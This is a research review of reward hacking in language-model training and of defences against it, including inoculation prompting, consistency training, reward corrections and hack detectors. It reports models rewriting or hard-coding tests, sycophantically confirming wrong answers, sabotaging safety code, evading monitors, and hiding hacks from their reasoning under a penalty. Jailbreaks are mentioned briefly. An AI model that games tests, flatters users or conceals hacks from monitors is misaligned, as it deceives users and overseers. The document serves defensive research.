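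The third setting was medical chat, where a patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. An answer scored 1 if it agreed with a physician's reference answer, and a wrong answer scored 0.5 if it agreed with the patient. Always agreeing with the patient scores 0.75 on average, so answering independently scores higher only if the model is right more than about three-quarters of the time. This sycophancy resembles a rater error of preference, because the reward itself includes a bonus for agreement, and a reward model that predicted this reward perfectly would still give the bonus.

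Wong and colleagues studied monitors mainly in the coding setting, then used the lessons to design monitors for the other two. Each setting had its own monitor, so only the design advice carried over. Some of the resulting methods reduced hacking to its level before training. They also found that policies can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors, and that adding easier problems can reduce hacking. The finding about easier problems fits Lyu and colleagues' result that policies exploited AI judges only on hard problems.

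### Hacking that spreads from one task to another

A defence against one kind of hacking might also indirectly prevent others, if learning one exploit makes a model more likely to use another. Wong and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) as early evidence that models generalize from simple hacks to complex ones. More recent experiments have measured this effect between particular kinds of hacking.

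In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one only on sycophancy raised the share of coding tasks it gamed from 4.2% to 28.3%. Both starting figures come from the model before reinforcement learning. Without a similar model trained on honest coding, we can't tell how much of these increases came from learning to hack and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

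*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a comparison. In its arithmetic game, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. Its reward depends only on whether the test passes, so it can also earn the reward by changing the target or rewriting the test to accept anything. Because the arithmetic is easy to check, the researchers always know whether the model solved the problem.

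They first fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was fine-tuned on these solutions first, it ended up cheating on 96% of problems.

The researchers then gave the trained models ordinary Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with some tests visible and others hidden. An AI monitor, whose judgements agreed moderately to substantially with people's, checked the solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share that cheated had risen from 3% to 38%. The model had rewritten the test in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval it hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. This suggests that it had learned something more general than one trick.

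When Khalifa and colleagues penalized cheating in the arithmetic game, the cheating rate on HumanEval fell to 15% with the largest penalty. About two-thirds of the increase therefore depended on the reward for cheating in the game. This is good evidence that stopping one hack can reduce another, although both hacks were in coding and neither involved pleasing a rater.

Learning to hack rewards may also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. Khalifa and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. Developers therefore have a reason to limit what a model learns from a hack even when they can't stop the hack from earning reward.

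### Inoculation prompting

One way to do this is to ask for the unwanted behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on flawed examples after adding an instruction that asked for the flaw. When the examples were coding solutions that pass only the visible test, for instance, the instruction asked for code that works on that test and fails on other inputs. After training, users prompt the model without the instruction.

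Wichers and colleagues sketch why this might work. Suppose the training data push a habit towards a rate of 90%. Before training, the model shows the habit 10% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 85% of the time when the prompt asks for it. Training with the instruction has to raise the rate by only 5 percentage points. If the same change carries over to ordinary prompts, the habit rises from 10% to 15% on those prompts, instead of to 90%. With an instruction that produced the habit only 20% of the time, training would have to raise the rate by 70 points, so the instruction would give much less protection.

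If the sketch is right, instructions that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training should protect better. In four of five cases, the correlation between the two was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it hack before training, but they still reduced how much hacking it learned. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) mentions later work that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt. A fixed prompt can't be the whole explanation, because instructions unrelated to hacking did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests.

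**Test gaming.** Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B on coding solutions that all hard-coded the expected output. The model wrote more correct solutions and hacked less when trained with inoculation than without it, and two of the four instructions made it better than before training. It could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the flawed solutions. Mixtral also became slightly better than it was before training, with every instruction they tried.

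**Sycophancy.** Gemma 2B was trained on arithmetic questions in which the user proposed an answer and the model praised the user and confirmed it. The user was always right in training, but the model learned to confirm wrong answers as well. Most instructions that told the model the user was correct reduced this, but the wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, while changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

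Inoculation with instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly did not reduce agreement with wrong answers, even within one model and one set of examples. Developers who use inoculation to prevent sycophancy therefore have to name the specific form they want to prevent.

Inoculation can also block traits the researchers want the model to learn. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, they tried to teach empathy from examples that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from learning playfulness but also from learning empathy, probably because playful responses tend to be empathetic anyway. Inoculating against flattery could likewise keep a model from learning warmth.

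A developer using this method needs to be able to describe the behaviour, but doesn't need to know whether the raters or the reward model caused it, so in principle the method could work against both kinds of error. But these experiments used fixed examples, and reinforcement learning is harder because the policy produces its own responses and keeps changing.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

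Wong, Engels and Nanda's earlier *Steering RL Training* (2025) tested inoculation on the same test-overwriting loophole. Without a defence, the trained policy hacked 79% of the time. Inoculation gave modest protection that varied widely between runs. Some runs ended with little hacking, while in others the policy learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that reduced hacking most also reduced coding performance most. A penalty based on perfect knowledge of which responses were hacks reduced hacking to about zero and slightly improved performance.

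*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) likewise reports partial and inconsistent protection on coding tasks. It also reports that a stronger KL penalty suppressed hacking, but mostly by preventing the policy from learning anything. Accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

Khalifa and colleagues compared inoculation with other remedies in the arithmetic game, using the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them held hacking below 20%, but their effects on honest performance were very different.

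| Remedy | Problems really solved | What developers need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict warning in the prompt | Falls to zero | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Milder warning | About 40% | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Inoculation | Falls early, then partly recovers | Knowledge of the loophole |
| Penalty for hacking | Recovers and keeps improving | A way to detect edited files during training |
| Removing hacks before fine-tuning | About 78% | A correctness check on the examples, once |

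With inoculation, the models hacked nearly 100% of the time during training and hardly at all after the researchers removed the instruction. The result is much cleaner than in *Steering RL Training*, perhaps because Khalifa and colleagues' instruction described the exact loophole. The most protective instruction in *Steering RL Training* also described the exact loophole. But a developer who can describe a loophole that precisely can often close it. The poor performance early in training is to be expected, since a policy that hacks on every problem gets no reward for learning to solve one.

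The penalties worked even though a detected hack still received a reward of 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. At p = 0.25, hacking therefore gave a higher expected reward than an honest attempt with less than a 75% chance of success. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more.

Inoculated behaviour can also return under other prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with an instruction that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Earlier work had found that training with such an instruction reduced misbehaviour in standard tests, but the model still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a harmless one.

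Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. Its main attraction may be that it helps prevent hacking from leading to broader misalignment. *Steering RL Training* notes that Anthropic had found it effective for this purpose, but had not examined its effect on hacking itself or on performance after training.

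### Recontextualization

Azarbal and colleagues introduced recontextualization in 2025 to reduce specification gaming without changing the specification. Unlike inoculation, which trains on responses that contain the unwanted behaviour, recontextualization is meant to avoid producing such responses. The model first answers a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on that answer as if the prompt had permitted or invited misbehaviour. For example, a model might write code after being told to solve the problem properly, and then be trained on that code as if it had been told to pass the tests by any means.

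The policy thus learns to behave well even when the prompt invites it to misbehave. Unlike inoculation, this method doesn't require the policy to hack throughout training. But it depends on the discouraging prompt working, since a policy that hacks despite the warning would still learn from the reward.

### Consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method closely related to recontextualization. The method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in something that should not affect the answer. For sycophancy, one prompt is a plain multiple-choice question, and the other is the same question with a statement that the user likes a particular wrong answer. The model answers the first prompt and is then fine-tuned to give the same answer to the second.

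A second version penalizes the squared difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, over the text they share. An earlier test on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, showed why this might help. When the researchers copied the activations from the plain question into the model as it read the question with the user's opinion, it avoided sycophancy 86% of the time instead of 49%.

The table shows how often each model avoided choosing the user's wrong answer.

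| Model | Before | Trained for consistent answers | Trained for consistent activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. The gains were smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already the least sycophantic.

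Consistency training needs no labels for the right answers, because it uses the model's own answer to the plain question as the target. It therefore corrects only errors caused by the user's opinion. If training has taught a model to write persuasive but wrong arguments, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the wrong argument will also appear in response to the plain question, and consistency training would preserve it. Irpan and colleagues similarly note that a model that behaves badly on plain prompts could become consistently unsafe. They did not test the method on gaming of coding tests, where the prompt often contains no misleading addition to remove.

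Consistency training also leaves the reward unchanged, so developers would do better to run it after RLHF or alongside it than before. Gemma 3 27B chose the user's wrong answer 32.2% of the time before training for consistent answers and 20.5% afterwards. If developers then optimized Gemma against a reward model fitted to raters who prefer agreement 60% of the time, ideal training at β = 0.1 would raise the rate to 94%, compared with 96% without consistency training.

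Irpan and colleagues also tested the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. Training for consistent answers cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, while training for consistent activations cut it only to 52.2%. But training for consistent answers also reduced the share of harmless prompts in a similar style that the model answered, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

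Jailbreaks are adversarial inputs to the policy, not to a reward model. A policy that resists them can still learn to write gibberish that a reward model scores highly, because training rewards it for doing so. The jailbreak results show that one method can reduce both sycophancy and the success of jailbreaks, but they are not evidence that a defence against rater errors also works against reward-model errors, or the reverse.

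## How to tell whether a defence removed an exploit or moved it

After a defence is applied, an exploit may become rarer because the policy has stopped exploiting the reward, or because it now earns the same reward through a different exploit. Beigi and colleagues measured sycophancy, length and code gaming, so their results could not distinguish a policy that had stopped exploiting the reward from one that had switched to a fourth exploit. The same doubt applies to any claim that a defence works or that it transfers.

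Lamparth and colleagues call such a switch "reward bias substitution". Unwanted features of responses tend to correlate with one another, and many also correlate with quality. If developers stop one feature from raising the score, training still pushes the policy towards a high score, so the policy may rely more on other features that the reward model overrates.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

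Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues had fooled with gibberish. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in the response. They ran each setting four times for 600 steps, with a different random seed each time. Afterwards the trained model answered 1,000 open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right.

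| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers given up when the user objected | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

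The penalty shortened responses as intended, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that the policy was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused neither decline. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both and judged the penalty a success. Sycophancy, in the last row, did not change significantly.

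The researchers' explanation is that expressing doubt takes words. Earlier studies had found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers, so a policy that must be brief can raise its score by dropping its hedges.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the larger penalty, but 15 of the extra 19 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the policy had come to rely more on the reward model's preference for confidence. They used one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts. The 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

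If the explanation is right, the penalty may have replaced a reward-model error with a rater error. The high scores of extremely long answers are mostly reward-model error, but those of overconfident answers may come from the raters too. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual mistakes in assertive text. Raters might therefore endorse the overconfident answers, and if they do, fresh ratings would not correct the error.

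### Why a fixed test set can't show the difference

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the trained policy. They ask whether true value rose or fell, and whether any unwanted feature changed besides the one that the correction targeted. The possible outcomes are:

- Success: true value rises and no other unwanted feature changes.
- Contaminated success: true value rises, but another unwanted feature changes too.
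- Substitution: another unwanted feature changes, and true value falls or stays the same.
- Overcorrection: true value falls and no other unwanted feature changes.
- No effect: neither true value nor any other unwanted feature changes.

Another label covers corrections whose outcome depends on the data developers used to design them. Overcorrection can mean that the correction was too strong, or that the feature carried useful information. Developers can tell these apart by trying weaker corrections. If one raises true value, the original was too strong.

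Taken literally, these definitions count any change in another unwanted feature as contamination, even an improvement. A sycophancy defence that also shortened padded answers would be a contaminated success, although developers hope for this kind of transfer. Anyone using the scheme to study transfer should therefore report whether each feature increased or decreased.

Developers usually check a correction by running the reward model on a fixed test set before and after making it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed this way can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developers know the true value of every response in the set.

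A simplified version of their argument uses three features: length, confidence and quality. Suppose that each varies normally among the starting model's responses, with a standard deviation of 1, and that only quality matters for true value. The reward is

0.1 × length + b × confidence + w × quality,

where b and w are positive. In this setting, ideal training shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. At β = 0.1, deleting the length term lowers average length by one standard deviation. It changes the average of every other feature by minus that feature's correlation with length. The table applies the same correction to four starting models with invented correlations.

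| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are identical. The outcomes differ because the starting models give different responses, and the test set doesn't include those responses.

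Developers can partly solve this problem by building the test set from their own starting model's responses. In the simplified example, they could then measure the correlations and predict the outcome. But real reward models are more complicated, and strong optimization favours responses too rare to appear in such a sample.

Many test scores also miss changes in the size of score gaps, because they record only which response in a pair gets the higher score. If a correction halves every gap, all the rankings stay the same, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. The weaker optimization is easy to mistake for transfer, as it was with Beigi and colleagues' poorly trained Auditor. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction, which would reveal the change.

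### What published corrections have and haven't measured

Lamparth and colleagues retested a length correction published by Huang and colleagues. The correction estimates how scores rise with length across a collection of responses and subtracts that trend. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five reward models had switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. When the Allen Institute's reward model chose from 64 candidate answers to each school arithmetic problem, the correction lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

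The method from *One Bias After Another*, which deletes a length direction from the reward model's activations, did better. It weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models on general instructions, and four of them then chose better responses. Three of the researchers who ran the retest had helped develop this method, so an outside replication would be useful.

Their survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five showed true value falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the retests just described. Another 12, including Eisenstein and colleagues' work on ensembles, reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13, including Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality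 of a trained policy. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. Many of these corrections may have worked, but the published results are not enough to tell.

Measuring several features of the trained policy's responses can show whether a defence removed an exploit or moved it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to classify the outcome correctly if the measurements include true value and every unwanted feature. Developers can rarely meet either condition for open-ended tasks, so a more modest check is to use the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short training run and compare the results with those from the uncorrected model. The comparison should cover at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness, and the judge of correctness should not rely on the same criteria as the reward. The test should also be run on at least two starting models from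 different families, since the starting model can decide the outcome.

A good result on such a panel shows only that no measured feature got worse. Some features are easy to justify including because they are already known to correlate with the target. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After allowing for differences between models and prompts, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although it did not measurably increase sycophancy in their training experiment.

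### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Measuring the policy's output isn't enough if training has changed the output that developers use as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The measurements come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

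During the run, features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who judged the penalty by reading the reasoning would have thought it was working.

Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have recorded a fall from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because Google measured features associated with hacking, not the number of hacks.

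In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the penalty, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them in the affected run. That run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the effect could be quite different in size elsewhere. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A defence needs checking against evidence that the training reward isn't based on, such as the files a model changed or answers that someone can verify.

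### What detectors recognise

Developers often use a language model to look for hacks in a policy's output. If the detector recognises one exploit much better than another, a policy that switches from the first to the second will seem to have improved. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined 11 public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries covering six kinds of behaviour. They then tested six models, without extra training, on about 5,000 responses from six of the datasets. The best model ranked a hack above a clean response 96% of the time.

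The table shows the share of responses that the models classified correctly. It leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the test was complete.

| Behaviour | Four stronger models | GPT-5 Nano |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering with the code that computes the reward | 98–100% | 58% |
| Style gaming, such as padding | 91–95% | 66% |
| Deception | 90–92% | 90% |
| Gaming an evaluation, such as hard-coding answers | 79–92% | 86% |
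| Interfering with the test environment (at most 43 cases) | 54–72% | 79% |
| Sycophancy | not tested | not tested |

The high detection rates for style gaming probably overstate how well detectors would do in RLHF. Many of the examples come from tasks whose prompts state the scoring rule. One prompt asks for a recommendation letter and states that the score depends partly on the number of positive words, so a letter full of superlatives is easy to recognise as gaming. In RLHF, developers usually don't know which features the reward model overrates.

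Sycophancy is missing because it appears in the benchmark only as multiple-choice questions, which Quan and colleagues used in a separate experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to detect hacks in one format and tested it on both. When trained on open-ended responses, the model had an AUC of 0.997 on that format but 0.445 on multiple choice, which is worse than guessing. When trained on multiple choice, it scored 0.999 on that format and 0.492 on open-ended responses. Before fine-tuning, it scored 0.587 on multiple choice and 0.783 on open-ended responses, so training on either format made it worse at the other. The formats also contain different mixtures of behaviour, so the failure could be due to the change in format or the change in behaviour, but in either case a detector's success against tampering is no evidence that it will detect sycophancy.

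The four stronger models were also 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on responses from two datasets of long tasks involving tools than on responses from the other four datasets. The two groups of datasets differ in many ways besides length, but the long tasks most resemble the work for which developers would want a monitor.

When a defence has made hacking rare, false alarms make it hard to tell from a detector's flag count alone whether the policy still hacks occasionally or has stopped. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses, and its overall accuracy implies that it caught about 89% of the hacks. If a defence has reduced hacking to 1% of responses, 1,000 responses will produce about 9 correct flags and 22 false ones.

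Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC only from 0.977 to 0.950. A good detector can therefore find many hacks from actions alone, which is encouraging given Google's experience. However, Quan and colleagues did not test policies that had learned to evade a monitor.

### Diagnosing a suspicious response

After a detector flags a response, three checks, ordered from least to most effort, help developers work out whether the reward model or the raters caused the high score. Each check compares the flagged response with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, because a score of zero means different things in different reward models.

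1. Score both responses with independently trained reward models, preferably including some fitted to other raters' comparisons. If they put the suspicious response far behind, the original reward model has probably made an error of its own. If they also put it ahead, they may all share an error, the raters may have made one, or the response may be good.
2. Ask ordinary raters to compare the two under the original training conditions, which is the endorsement test. If they choose the suspicious response much less often than its score implies, the reward model has made an error, whatever the other reward models say.
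3. Give experts plenty of time, sources and tools, and ask them to compare the same two responses. If they reject a response that the raters endorsed, the raters have made an error.

The combinations point to different causes.

| Other reward models' scores | Ordinary raters | Experts | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Reject | Reject | An error of this reward model |
| High | Reject | Reject | An error that the reward models share |
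| High | Endorse | Reject | A rater error that the reward models learned |
| Low | Endorse | Reject | A rater error that the other reward models did not learn |
| High or low | Reject | Endorse | A reward-model error that offsets a rater error |
| High or low | Endorse | Endorse | Probably none |

The fifth row shows why the check shouldn't end when the raters reject a response. They may dislike a correct but unwelcome answer that the reward model scored higher than they would. Refitting the reward model to their votes would then make a good answer rarer.

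A few raters' votes can confirm a large reward-model error. In the Great Wall example, the scores imply that 71% of raters would prefer the nonsense text to the honest correction. If that were true, the chance of three or fewer out of ten choosing the nonsense would be below 1%, so ten votes would usually reveal the error. The padded answer would need about a hundred votes. Raters overrate it too, so developers should estimate how much each error contributes instead of looking for a single cause.

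The first check is the least reliable. Reward models can share errors, and Bukharin and colleagues found that only extreme disagreement between them is a useful sign of low quality.

Raters who know that a response is suspect will examine it more closely than they did when rating training data. Developers should therefore mix pairs containing suspect responses with ordinary pairs and not tell raters which are which. Experts can also miss a subtle mistake or enjoy flattery, so their approval of a response is weaker evidence than a rejection with a reason that others can check.

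The procedure also fails if the judges see only the final output. They need a record of what the policy did, which would reveal edited tests or an answer copied from a file.

Developers can apply the same checks to random samples of high-scoring responses from policies trained with and without the defence. Random sampling matters because checking only suspicious responses would miss exploits that look normal. Suppose that, of 100 responses from the undefended policy, 60 score highly because of reward-model errors and 20 because of rater errors. With the defence, the numbers are 10 and 55. Total exploitation has fallen from 80 to 65, but exploitation of the raters has nearly tripled. A developer who counted only reward-model errors would report that exploitation had fallen by five-sixths.

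Some faults appear only across many responses. A policy that is right 41% of the time but states 84% confidence may give no single answer that looks like an exploit, because one confident wrong answer could be an ordinary mistake. Testing the policy on even 50 questions with known answers would make a gap that large obvious.
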